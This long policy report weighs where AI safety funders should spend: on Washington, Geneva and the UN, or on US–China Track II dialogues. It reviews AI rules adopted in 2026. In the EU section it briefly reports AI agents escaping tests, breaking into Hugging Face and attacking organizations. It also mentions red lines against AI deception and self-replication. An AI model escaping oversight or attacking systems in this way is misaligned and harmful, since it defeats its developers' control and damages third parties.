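A little algebra shows how much the neglectedness argument can do. Suppose that each doubling of the money spent on a place does the same amount of good there. Let that amount be *g* for Geneva and *a* for American policy, and let funders already spend *x* on Geneva and *y* on American policy. The next dollar does more good in Geneva when

*g*/*a* > *x*/*y*.

SFF's 2025 recommendations included $400,000 for work in Geneva and, on a fairly narrow count, $5.68 million for work on American policy. The first amount is about 7% of the second. On those numbers, a funder who thinks work in Geneva is even a tenth as important as work on American policy should give the next dollar to Geneva.

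The result depends heavily on how much others are already spending. If other donors and governments were spending $2 million a year on similar work in Geneva (an invented figure), the threshold would rise from 7% to 42%, assuming the American total stayed the same. Funders may also have stayed away because they doubt UN work achieves much, in which case *g* is small and the lack of money is no reason to give more.

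The field is less empty than it was in 2021. The University of Oxford now has a program to build diplomatic capacity on frontier AI (Oxford AI Governance Initiative, *Oxford AI Diplomacy Lab*). The initiative that runs it is a large Open Philanthropy grantee, so some grants that appear British in the records may be paying for multilateral work. Morse, Trager and Lall proposed a design for the UN's scientific panel on AI while states were negotiating it (*Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, 2025). The Dutch institute Clingendael gave officials from Southeast Asia a four-day online course in December 2025 (*ASEAN officials and diplomats deepen regional cooperation on AI diplomacy*, 2026). A briefing in February 2026 covered the panel and the Dialogue, and its advice included giving a small core team the power to write the panel's reports (*Summary Multilateral AI Diplomacy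 Feb 5*, 2026).

General AI training for diplomats is therefore no longer a strong example of neglected work. Year-round help for UN missions on the risks of frontier AI probably still is one, because few organizations have both the technical knowledge and an office near the missions.

An AI safety funder could also fund travel, which doesn't require the institute. The resolution invites foundations to pay for people from developing countries to attend, and the UN publishes the names of those that do. For the 2026 meeting it listed the ASEAN Foundation, two German political foundations and the Slovak foreign ministry, none of which is an AI safety funder. Travel grants would help the governments that legitimacy is supposed to depend on, though they wouldn't make a delegate care about loss of control.

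### What success would look like

The institute received about $1.1 million for 2025 from Open Philanthropy and SFF. A funder can't expect a group of that size to produce a treaty or change an American vote. When Seifert and Stauffer started the institute, they set more modest goals to meet within two years. For example, policymakers would use what they learned in the institute's training and understand catastrophic risks better. The founders planned to measure this with surveys and case studies, and the board would decide whether the institute had succeeded.

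These are sensible tests of the training, but like the figures for Horizon and GovAI fellows, they lack a comparison group. If more missions want a course than the institute can teach at once, it could choose the order at random and compare missions that have taken the course with those still waiting. It could ask both groups to find the weak points in a draft text. A funder would learn more from the results than from asking participants whether they enjoyed the workshop.

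Influence on drafting is easier to trace than most policy influence because the UN and others publish successive drafts. A funder could list what the institute recommended for the panel in 2025, then remove anything that was already in the first draft or that other groups had also proposed. The institute could fairly claim influence over any remaining recommendation that reached the final resolution, especially if a negotiator confirmed it. Even one such clause would be a good result for a group this small.

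The next opportunity is in 2027. Unlike their predecessors, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue have to hold consultations among governments and agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance, which will feed into the review that decides the future of the panel and the Dialogue. If the understandings include incident reporting, which the institute proposed in 2023 and the resolution left out, that would be a success worth investigating. If they repeat the four areas of agreement from Geneva, the lowest-common-denominator objection will look stronger.

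In October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of South Korea and of Saint Kitts and Nevis, a country of about 50,000 people, to run the consultations and write the summary. The Saint Kitts and Nevis mission is unlikely to have its own specialist in frontier AI, so a few weeks of expert help there could matter more than another large workshop. Its ambassador could later tell a funder whether the help had changed the summary.

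## The case for funding direct dialogue between the United States, China and other states

A treaty on frontier AI signed by every UN member except the United States and China would not cover about 90% of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers. An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Supporters of direct dialogue conclude that neither the UN nor Congress is the quickest way to common rules. They would start with the few powers that can build frontier models or delay their production, and help each learn what the others fear and which limits they might accept.

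### How a Track II dialogue is meant to work

*International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023, published by IAPS) is the nearest thing to a manual for such talks. It argues that the bad relationship between the United States and China makes talks more valuable, because researchers in the two countries are unlikely to share safety information otherwise.

Supporters of these dialogues have in mind mostly technical experts, and no participant would represent a government. The participants would work out together how advanced AI could escape its developers' control and which tests or safeguards would help, then take their conclusions home to officials and employers. If they keep meeting, both countries would also have people who know each other and can still talk when official contacts stop.

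Organizers can make dialogue easier by meeting somewhere fairly neutral, such as Singapore or Switzerland, and by inviting people from third countries so that the event looks less like a contest. Guest and colleagues advise against dwelling on military uses of AI, because that encourages people to think about winning. They also suggest publishing a statement, because each country may be holding back from safety measures because it expects the other to do so too.

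A simple model shows when a statement could help. Suppose a government gains *G* if both countries adopt a safety rule, loses *L* if it adopts the rule alone, and gains nothing if it doesn't adopt it. If it thinks the other country will adopt the rule with probability *p*, going ahead is worthwhile when

*p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*).

If, for illustration, *L* is three times *G*, the government has to be more than 75% sure that the other side will comply. A warning signed by the other country's leading scientists might raise *p*. Reliable checks on compliance would reduce *L*, because the government could discover cheating early and drop the rule. If *L* fell to equal *G*, the threshold would drop to 50%.

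The model assumes that neither government wants to cheat. If a government would do best by breaking the rule while its rival keeps it, reassurance won't help, and compliance will depend almost entirely on the technical checks. Much of the disagreement about dialogue is about which of these situations the AI race resembles.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023 with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. FAR.AI, an American research nonprofit, organized the first meeting, according to its own account, *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). The Safe AI Forum, which now runs the series, began as a FAR.AI project and became independent in 2025 (*Safe AI Forum Spins Out From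 FAR.AI*, 2025). Fynn Heide, who wrote the manual with two others, heads the forum. Coefficient has given the forum two grants.

The table summarizes the five meetings. The first four entries are based on IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, and the last is based on the full English statement in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026) from Tsinghua AIR, the institute Zhang founded.

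| Meeting | Main subject | What the signatories wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | Uncontrolled development of frontier AI | Coordinated action on safety research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines | No AI that copies or improves itself autonomously, seeks power, deceives its creators, or enables weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks |
| Venice, September 2024 | AI safety as a global public good | Emergency agreements, safety guarantees from developers, more research on verification |
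| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI systems that deceive people | Mandatory safety evaluations, and verifiable red lines with an international body behind them |
| London, April 2026 | Attacks by criminals, terrorists and lone individuals | Legally binding tests before release, shared warnings about cyber threats, mandatory screening of DNA orders |

The proposals have become more specific. The signatories in London wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability that would trigger testing and a delayed release, under "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone." They also said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate.

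The subject has also changed. The Beijing and Shanghai statements were largely about AI that escapes human control, which puts the blame on the countries and companies building it. The London statement is mostly about misuse by outsiders, with loss of control as a later danger. This may have been a good tactical choice, because rival governments can agree more easily on a common enemy than on limits for their own laboratories. But the London statement has no equivalent of the Shanghai statement's international body for standards and verification.

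Most signatories are academics. Chinese signatories have included the chief executive of Zhipu AI, ByteDance's head of research, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who signed three of the first four statements. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed twice. No signatory of those four statements is listed as working for OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

Access to officials has also been uneven. The scientists presented the Beijing and Shanghai statements to senior Chinese officials and company executives. In Venice they met policymakers and a former president of Ireland. IDAIS's accounts of the first four meetings mention no senior American officials, so the dialogues have probably had more chance to influence Chinese officials than American ones.

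### Looking for an effect on policy

Supporters of dialogue often cite the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957, brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War, and received the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* credits Pugwash with influencing several arms control treaties, including the Partial Test Ban Treaty. Noema's publisher, the Berggruen Institute, co-hosted the Venice dialogue, so it has an interest in the comparison. The test ban came six years after the first conference, so even by Noema's account the influence took time.

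There is no comparable evidence yet that IDAIS changed a government's policy, though some influential people in China share its concerns. Zheng Nanning briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July, he warned that people could lose control of AI that repeatedly improves itself, according to *Special Edition*, a newsletter from the Chinese safety group Concordia AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thinks a speech by Xi Jinping may reflect the influence of experts in China's new AI safety association.

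Those experts might have held the same views without IDAIS. Some official Chinese positions also came too early for IDAIS to have caused them. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by the American AI safety nonprofit MIRI, quotes a foreign ministry initiative that supported discussing an international AI institution within the UN. The initiative dates from October 2023, the same month as the first dialogue.

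A funder could get better evidence by asking the officials who received the Beijing red lines what they did with them. The London statement will be the easiest to trace because its hacking threshold for delaying a release is distinctive enough to recognize in a later agreement.

### Astralis in Asia and Europe

The Astralis Foundation looks for work that American donors find hard to fund. Its undated job advertisement, *AI Governance Fund Lead*, describes a pooled fund called Shared Horizons, which focuses mainly on European and Chinese policy. Five donors had contributed $5.8 million, which the fund had passed on to 11 organizations. Astralis wanted to deploy $15 million through the fund the following year and to become the leading non-American grantmaker for international AI governance within three years. Manifund reports that by August 2026, Astralis as a whole had mobilized more than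 $60 million that year.

Astralis reasons that European and Chinese rules will affect AI development everywhere, yet both places have little philanthropic money and expertise relative to their importance. It also believes that European money "commands a premium" there. It doesn't explain why, but the Pugwash conferences offer one possible reason. Guest and colleagues recount that the conferences lost credibility in the United States because much of their money came from Cyrus Eaton, whom Americans saw as biased toward communism. A Chinese university could have similar doubts about Coefficient, whose leaders want democracies to stay ahead in AI. Astralis accepts no money from governments, major AI companies or their employees, and no single donor dominates its funding.

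A later advertisement from the Astralis Foundation lists Asia, "particularly China and Singapore," among its priorities, along with European AI policy, middle powers, training and public understanding. Manifund names three grantees: the Simon Institute, the EU team of the Institute for Law & AI, and the Singapore AI Safety Hub. The hub opened as a co-working and events space for people in the field. Running such a space is very different from diplomacy, but a country with its own specialists can test models itself and is a more useful host for talks between others.

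None of the three is in mainland China. Between the two advertisements, Astralis also dropped China from its preferred locations for staff and added San Francisco. It may have Chinese grantees that it prefers not to name, since publicity about foreign money could cause them trouble, so outsiders can't tell how much of the Chinese part of the strategy it has carried out.

### Founders Pledge and its conveners

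Founders Pledge supports dialogue because of a broader concern with war and great-power competition. Its *2025 Impact Report*, which covers the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, argues that every potentially catastrophic problem requires international cooperation and that tension between the great powers threatens that cooperation. Retired officials and other experts can keep talking during a crisis, when their governments may struggle to start. The fund therefore wants to build these channels of communication beforehand, and it made six grants for them in 2025.

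| Convener | Amount | What the grant supports |
|---|---|---|
| Pacific Forum | $250,000 | US–China–Russia talks, mainly on nuclear weapons and strategy |
| Center for a New American Security | $250,000 | Talks on AI among experts from the US, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan |
| INHR | $200,000 | Talks between the US, China and others on advanced AI and biosecurity |
| Institute for Security and Technology | $140,000 | Planning for US–China talks on superintelligence and related threats |
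| Brookings and Hoover | $50,000 | Briefings for US officials on the results of US–China AI talks |
| Inter Mediate | $40,000 | Contacts between nuclear experts from rival states |

The six grants total $930,000, about 55% of what the fund gave that year. At least $690,000 of that went through American institutions. Only $390,000 was for work on AI talks that include China, and the largest AI grant in the table was for a dialogue that leaves China out.

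Founders Pledge has a reason for the omission. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan control much of the world's chipmaking and chipmaking equipment, so rules on frontier AI would need their cooperation, and they had no standing forum for discussing it. But the agenda includes export controls as well as safety standards. Chinese officials could reasonably see the meeting as an effort to contain China, even if the participants spend most of their time on safety.

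The small Brookings–Hoover grant addresses the weakness in IDAIS's record because it pays for roundtables and briefings with members of the US administration. The grant for planning US–China talks has a similar aim, because Founders Pledge wants the topics to appeal to the current administration. If Washington is the harder audience to reach, briefings like these may be more useful than another joint statement.

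Dialogue may have become less of a priority since then. The five frontier AI grants that Founders Pledge described for the first half of 2026 paid for model evaluations, coordination among AI policy groups, and CLTR's efforts to defend Britain's safety institutions, and none was for international talks. The fund wasn't short of money, with about $7.5 million available in December 2025. However, Christian Ruhl, who had co-led it, left that role during 2026. The list also covers only AI projects, so a new nuclear dialogue wouldn't appear there.

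### Other money for talks

In its April 2026 notice, Coefficient Giving said it wanted its China specialist to support "Chinese contributions to AI safety" as well as cooperation between China and the West. Those contributions could include research at Chinese universities that involves no diplomacy. By mid-October, Coefficient's careers page listed no open jobs, so it may have hired someone or stopped looking.

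Large American foundations that aren't AI safety funders also provide support. The Packard Foundation made its 2025 IDAIS grant under "Special Initiatives." It made a smaller grant in 2026 under its program on democracy, rights and governance, and described it as core support. The move to a regular program may mean Packard expects to stay involved.

The MacArthur Foundation's *Cambridge In America* lists two grants for a University of Cambridge project on AI and geopolitics: $500,000 over 38 months from 2023, and $600,000 over two years from 2026. Yearly funding nearly doubled, from about $158,000 to $300,000. MacArthur first described the project as taking a "rights-based approach" and later as a practical alternative to fears of an AI arms race. The project does research and holds meetings, so only part of the money pays for dialogue.

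### Influence, image and know-how

A professor who signs a statement can't commit a government, or even a university. Guest and colleagues accept this. They advise organizers to explain how little influence some participants have, so that nobody feels betrayed when a company ignores what its employee said. They also expect Chinese participants to have closer ties to their government than Americans do. Those ties help a warning reach Beijing, but also restrict what participants can say. Foreign colleagues may not know whether they are hearing a personal opinion or an official line.

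Dialogue can also make a country look responsible without changing what it does. Chinese institutions publicize the meetings, and Tsinghua's English report on the London meeting, *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), names its own experts first in the title. But this publicity also spreads the warnings. On the Chinese news site Huanqiu, Gu (2025), in *AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家*, told readers that future AI could escape human control with catastrophic results, and Tsinghua AIR published the London statement in both Chinese and English.

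The signatories' actions at work are a better test of their sincerity. Zhipu's chief executive signed the Beijing red lines in 2024, so a funder could ask which of its models Zhipu has since tested for deception or self-replication. If it has tested none, that would support the critics.

American participants face a different problem with appearances. Colleagues may accuse them of helping an adversary, and officials may resent private citizens who seem to be conducting foreign policy. Guest and colleagues note that Lyndon Johnson's administration avoided Pugwash for fear of such attacks. They recommend inviting third countries and reminding critics of earlier cooperation between rivals. Conveners with Republican contacts, such as the Hoover Institution, probably offer better protection.

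The remaining worry is that researchers will teach each other how to build more powerful AI. This could speed up the race or spread dangerous methods to more developers, and companies that fear it may forbid their staff to attend. Guest and colleagues would set rules against sharing technical details and keep the discussion conceptual. But they also want participants to discuss research findings and safer ways to develop AI, because scientists cooperate best on technical problems. Verification is particularly hard to discuss under such rules, since people can't design a check on a data center without discussing how it works.

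For IDAIS the leak risk is probably modest, because most signatories are academics without access to a company's latest model. That also limits their influence. Bringing in more people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and their Chinese competitors would make the statements matter more to the industry, but it would also increase the risk of leaks.

### Between Washington and Geneva

Money for dialogue often passes through Washington, where the Center for a New American Security, Brookings and the Carnegie Endowment are based. Scott Singer convenes Track II talks at Carnegie, according to the author note to Singer and Munga's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Even MacArthur's money for the Cambridge project goes to an American charity, in New York.

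The links to the UN are just as close. Bengio helped found IDAIS and now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel. China, the country Track II organizers most want to include, has long said it prefers to discuss AI institutions within the UN. The Safe AI Forum studies how countries could report AI incidents and communicate in a crisis, according to *Safe AI Forum*, a page by the research training program MATS. The Simon Institute also included incident reporting in its proposals to the UN. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists both groups as participants, along with the Singapore AI Safety Hub and researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a Chinese government research academy.

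A funder can therefore support dialogue while holding either of the other views. A funder who puts American law first might pay for talks so that Beijing doesn't mistake a safety rule for an attack on Chinese industry, while one who puts the UN first might want the two largest AI powers to settle their worst disagreements before 191 other delegations join in.

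## Which governments and forums have changed AI rules since 2025

Supporters of all four options can explain why no treaty on frontier AI exists yet, but they expect different things to happen in the meantime. Enough has happened since 2025 to check those expectations.

### What each case predicts

No funder has published forecasts of this kind, so these are only what the arguments imply.

The view that funders should put Washington first implies that foreign rules will have little effect on American developers until the United States has its own, and that other governments will then copy the American rules. A foreign law that binds OpenAI while Congress is still debating AI rules would count against this view.

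The British case implies that larger powers will adopt tools and institutions a middle power has built, and make commitments at meetings it calls. Supporters of Geneva expect shared findings first and commitments later. They can fairly ask for more time, since the UN's scientific panel published its preliminary report only in July 2026. Supporters of direct dialogue expect Washington and Beijing to reach understandings before Congress or the UN acts, using ideas experts worked out in unofficial talks.

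The table lists the main measures. Its last column includes only documented roles. Much policy advice is private, so "none known" is weak evidence that no funded group helped.

| Measure | Date | Does it bind, and whom? | Part played by funded groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law | September 2025 | Yes, large developers | Two groups sponsored the bill |
| US Executive Order 14409 | June 2026 | Federal agencies only | None known |
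| World AI Cooperation Organization | July 2026 | 29 states signed the founding agreement; no known limits on developers | None known |
| EU enforcement powers | August 2026 | Yes, anyone offering general-purpose models in the EU | Advice on the code of practice; a letter urging early enforcement |
| US–China dialogue and "joint guardrails" | September and November 2026 | Nobody | None known |
| Paris Call | November 2026 | Nobody legally; six countries and ten companies made promises | None known |
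| UN Secretary-General's call for a framework | November 2026 | Nobody | None known |
| Three proposals in Congress | December 2026 | Nobody yet | Advocacy on an earlier draft |

### Washington's order and Congress's bills

Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. The order gave agencies 60 days to design a classified way to measure how good a model is at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model." Its developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Under Section 3(c), none of this authorizes mandatory licensing.

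The order doesn't require any developer to take part. It is also narrow, because it wouldn't cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking. Tanner and colleagues point out that the only evaluative purpose stated for the 30 days is identifying covered models. The standards agency NIST has only a consultative role, although its Center for AI Standards and Innovation is the American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). The center had signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI the month before. The Institute for Law & AI's 2025 annual report puts the center's budget at roughly $10 million a year, around an eighth of what AISI reports.

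The administration finished the voluntary framework in August but hadn't published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls it a "de facto" licensing system and says it is unclear which models it covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Companies may have less choice than "voluntary" suggests. When the White House asked them that month to keep new models from AISI, it had already restricted their exports earlier in the year, which made the request hard to refuse.

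This is good evidence for the Washington argument's claim about jurisdiction, but weak evidence for its claim that other countries will follow, because governments can't copy a framework they can't read.

Congress has moved more slowly. In 2025 it considered suspending state AI laws, and the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) briefed congressional staff on the legal obstacles, including a rule that limits what the Senate can put in a budget bill. The Senate dropped the idea. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, then spent months looking for a Democrat to join a bill that would override state laws, and persuaded Lori Trahan. According to LawAI, Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had moved her to support the bill.

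A bipartisan AI draft released in June 2026 would have suspended state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, objected. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the sister organization of the Center for Responsible Innovation, ran an advertising campaign during the debate. The draft became the FRONTIER Act, whose July version covered any developer that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

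By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, as Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, compared the three main frontier proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much they would demand:

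- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm their models cause to others through unintended actions. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

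The MONITOR Act is close to the licensing Luke Muehlhauser favored in 2023, and the SAFE AI Act includes versions of two of Jaan Tallinn's published priorities, liability and speed limits. The funders' ideas are now part of the mainstream debate. It is much harder to tell whether their grants put them there, because Mythos and the summer's hacking incidents gave legislators other reasons to act. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate.

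### California

Developers already face a binding American safety law at the state level. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. A violation can cost up to $1 million. Two grantees of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), Encode and the Secure AI Project, officially sponsored the bill, which in California means they worked with its author to write and pass it.

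This is better evidence of influence than any available for the federal measures. LawAI also played a smaller, traceable part by sending comments in April 2025 to the expert group whose report helped lead to the law. LawAI was satisfied with the final version.

The White House tried to discourage such laws. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal grants. States went ahead anyway. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* sees an emerging consensus, across American states and other jurisdictions, on having developers write and publish safety frameworks. A funder who took "Washington first" literally would have missed Sacramento, where $899,000 of SFF's 2025 recommendations went to the two groups that sponsored the law. (That is the total for both groups, and they do other work too.)

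### Brussels

The European Union has the strongest binding rules on frontier developers, though none of the four cases puts it first. It adopted its AI Act in 2024. Duties for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, began a year later, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2, 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. Fines run to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The law applies regardless of where the developer is based, and refusing to answer an information request is itself an offense, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The strictest duties start at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

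The Commission began using the powers within weeks. By August 26 it had sent questions to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the AI agents that had escaped from tests that summer. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and Anthropic's had attacked three organizations. Bloomberg's sources said formal investigations could open in December or January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies.

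These cases will be difficult because the Act exempts research and the agents escaped during tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers therefore doubt that the Act applies. Bloomberg's sources suggest getting around the exemption by treating the escapes as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the EU controls what developers sell in Europe but has little say over what their models do before release, and a model may escape its developer's control long before anyone sells it.

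Enforcement also needs people. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that the Commission's AI Office has 145 staff, of whom 38 work on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission wants 38 more. A study by the group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 for general-purpose models alone by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

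The United States may push back too. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price." If the Commission drops a strong case against OpenAI under such pressure, supporters of Washington first can say they predicted it. So far the Commission hasn't backed down on general-purpose models. The EU postponed its separate rules for high-risk uses of AI by 16 months but didn't change the rules for these models.

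Funded groups' role in the EU's AI rules is better documented than their role in Congress. GovAI's Markus Anderljung helped lead the drafting of the code of practice, and LawAI's director, Christoph Winter, advised the AI Office on the law behind the code's safety chapter. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others signed the whole code, X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta didn't sign.

SaferAI, a French group that SFF supports, helped organize a letter urging the Commission to use its new powers early. SaferAI's policy lead, Chloé Touzet, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years." The Commission sent its requests within a month of the powers taking effect, but after several hacking incidents it would probably have done so without the letter.

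The Astralis Foundation, which supports LawAI's EU team, looks right about the importance of European rules, but it is unclear how useful more money would be. The main law has passed, so new grants would pay for work on enforcement, where think tanks' advice competes with that of companies' lawyers.

### Trump and Xi

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an official AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Congress had not passed a frontier AI law by then, so the United States can hold talks with China without one, though it may still need one to agree to substantial concessions.

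Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China, in its account, spoke of keeping AI "always under human control," according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that no written statement recorded this. By contrast, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House put it in writing.

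Spoken understandings have an advantage in Robert Putnam's two-level game because they don't yet require anybody to do anything, so nobody at home has to ratify them.

The incident channel is the most promising result for supporters of dialogue. In April 2026 the scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety called for shared warnings about cyber threats, and five months later the two governments announced something similar. But AI agents broke into several organizations during those five months, and those attacks alone could explain the channel. The scientists' influence would be clearer if the channel's definition of an incident included their hacking thresholds.

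### Paris, New York and Shanghai

France, Canada and four other countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* notes that the text has no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

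The companies conceded very little in the Paris Call, since OpenAI and Anthropic had already signed the EU's code, which is more detailed and is backed by law. The Paris Call would matter more if it led to alerts reaching governments outside the EU, and a funder could check in a year whether any had done so.

Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. The commitments would have to come from member states, and a Secretary-General can't oblige them to act. Guterres's term also ends on December 31, so his successor will be in office for nearly all of that year. Still, the call goes further than July's Global Dialogue did, and supporters of the Geneva approach could reasonably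 count it as movement from findings toward commitments.

China has been building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries had signed the founding agreement by the end of the 2026 Shanghai conference, according to Tanner and colleagues. It will probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for cooperation on innovation, and none of this suggests that it will limit developers in China or elsewhere.

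Washington has its own grouping, Pax Silica, a nonbinding initiative on supply chains for chips, minerals and AI. It grew to 24 signatories in June 2026, and at its summit the United States and 34 other countries issued a statement in favor of a pro-growth approach to AI. Both powers are offering their partners access to technology, which is what most governments asked for in their submissions to the UN. The G7 did less than either. Its ministers updated a reporting framework for AI developers in May, but its leaders didn't mention the framework in their June texts.

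### Binding outsiders through trade

Suppose a group of states wants rules on frontier AI and the United States or China won't join. Robert Trager and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed a way to put pressure on the holdouts. It works in four steps:

1. The participating states agree on minimum safety standards and set up an international organization to oversee them.
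2. Each state passes its own law and creates its own regulator, which deals with the developers in its territory.
3. The international organization checks the state's law and regulator, and certifies the whole jurisdiction if they are good enough. It doesn't inspect companies.
4. Members refuse imports of goods that use AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and may stop selling them the chips needed to build it.

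Civil aviation works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments supervise their airlines, and if a country's supervision is poor, the United States can refuse to let its airlines add US flights. The organization doesn't need the power to punish anyone, because other states use its standards to decide which airlines to let in.

Certifying countries has two attractions. Companies' secrets stay with their national regulators, which answers part of China's objection to foreign inspectors. It also closes a gap in the EU's approach. Under the AI Act a developer can comply for the models it sells in Europe while running riskier ones at home. Under certification, a safe product from an uncertified country would still be barred, so the home government would have to regulate everything its civilian developers do. (Military AI is outside the proposal.)

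A little arithmetic shows when the pressure would work. Let *V* be the yearly value of a country's AI-related exports, *s* the share that goes to members, and *k* what it would cost the country to adopt the standards, including any lead it thinks it would lose. Joining pays when

*s* × *V* > *k*.

In an invented example, a country's exports are worth $200 billion and meeting the standards would cost it $80 billion. If members buy 30% of the exports, staying out costs only $60 billion, so the country won't join. It joins once members buy more than 40%. Each new member raises this share, *s*, for the countries still outside, so a group near the threshold could grow quickly, while one that starts too small may never grow.

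The formula leaves out the members' own losses from the ban. A European government would have to refuse American goods made with AI, and by late 2026 it would be hard to find a large American company that doesn't use it. Customs officers couldn't trace AI through every supply chain, so a workable ban would have to be limited to a short list of products, such as access to the models themselves, and that would shrink *V*.

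Trade law is a smaller obstacle than it looks. The United States restricts shrimp imports from countries it hasn't certified as protecting sea turtles. The World Trade Organization objected in 1998 to how the United States applied this restriction, then accepted a revised version in 2001.

The chip part of the plan is harder without Washington. The Netherlands makes the most advanced chipmaking machines and could give real power to a group without the United States, but in June it joined the US-led Pax Silica.

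No government has adopted the certification proposal. Trager directs the Oxford AI Governance Initiative, but Open Philanthropy's large 2025 grant to it came well after the paper. A funder could develop the idea by paying for the missing work, such as deciding which products a ban would cover and what a certifier would look for in a national regulator.

### The ozone treaty and the landmine ban

Writers on AI governance often turn to two earlier agreements. In one the United States acted early, and in the other it stayed out.

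In 1978, the United States banned most aerosol sprays containing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol followed in 1987, after American negotiators pressed for cuts that several European governments resisted. This appears to fit the Washington case, since the domestic rule came before the international one.

The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, much as Trager and colleagues propose for AI. China and India held back until 1990, when the parties agreed to a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change, and both joined within two years. Governments signed the protocol before scientists had firmly established what was causing the ozone hole over Antarctica, then tightened its limits as the evidence improved. This supports a modest version of the Geneva argument, because shared findings led to stronger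 commitments, but a treaty with limits that could be tightened was already in place.

Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) gives national self-interest as a reason for American leadership on CFCs. Official estimates suggested that cutting CFCs would benefit the United States far more than it cost, even if no other country did the same. Nobody has persuaded the current administration that this is true of limits on frontier AI. Chemical companies could also sell substitutes for CFCs, while a developer that slows down has no obvious substitute for the model it didn't train. Executive Order 14409 is a much weaker early domestic step than the aerosol ban, because developers can ignore it.

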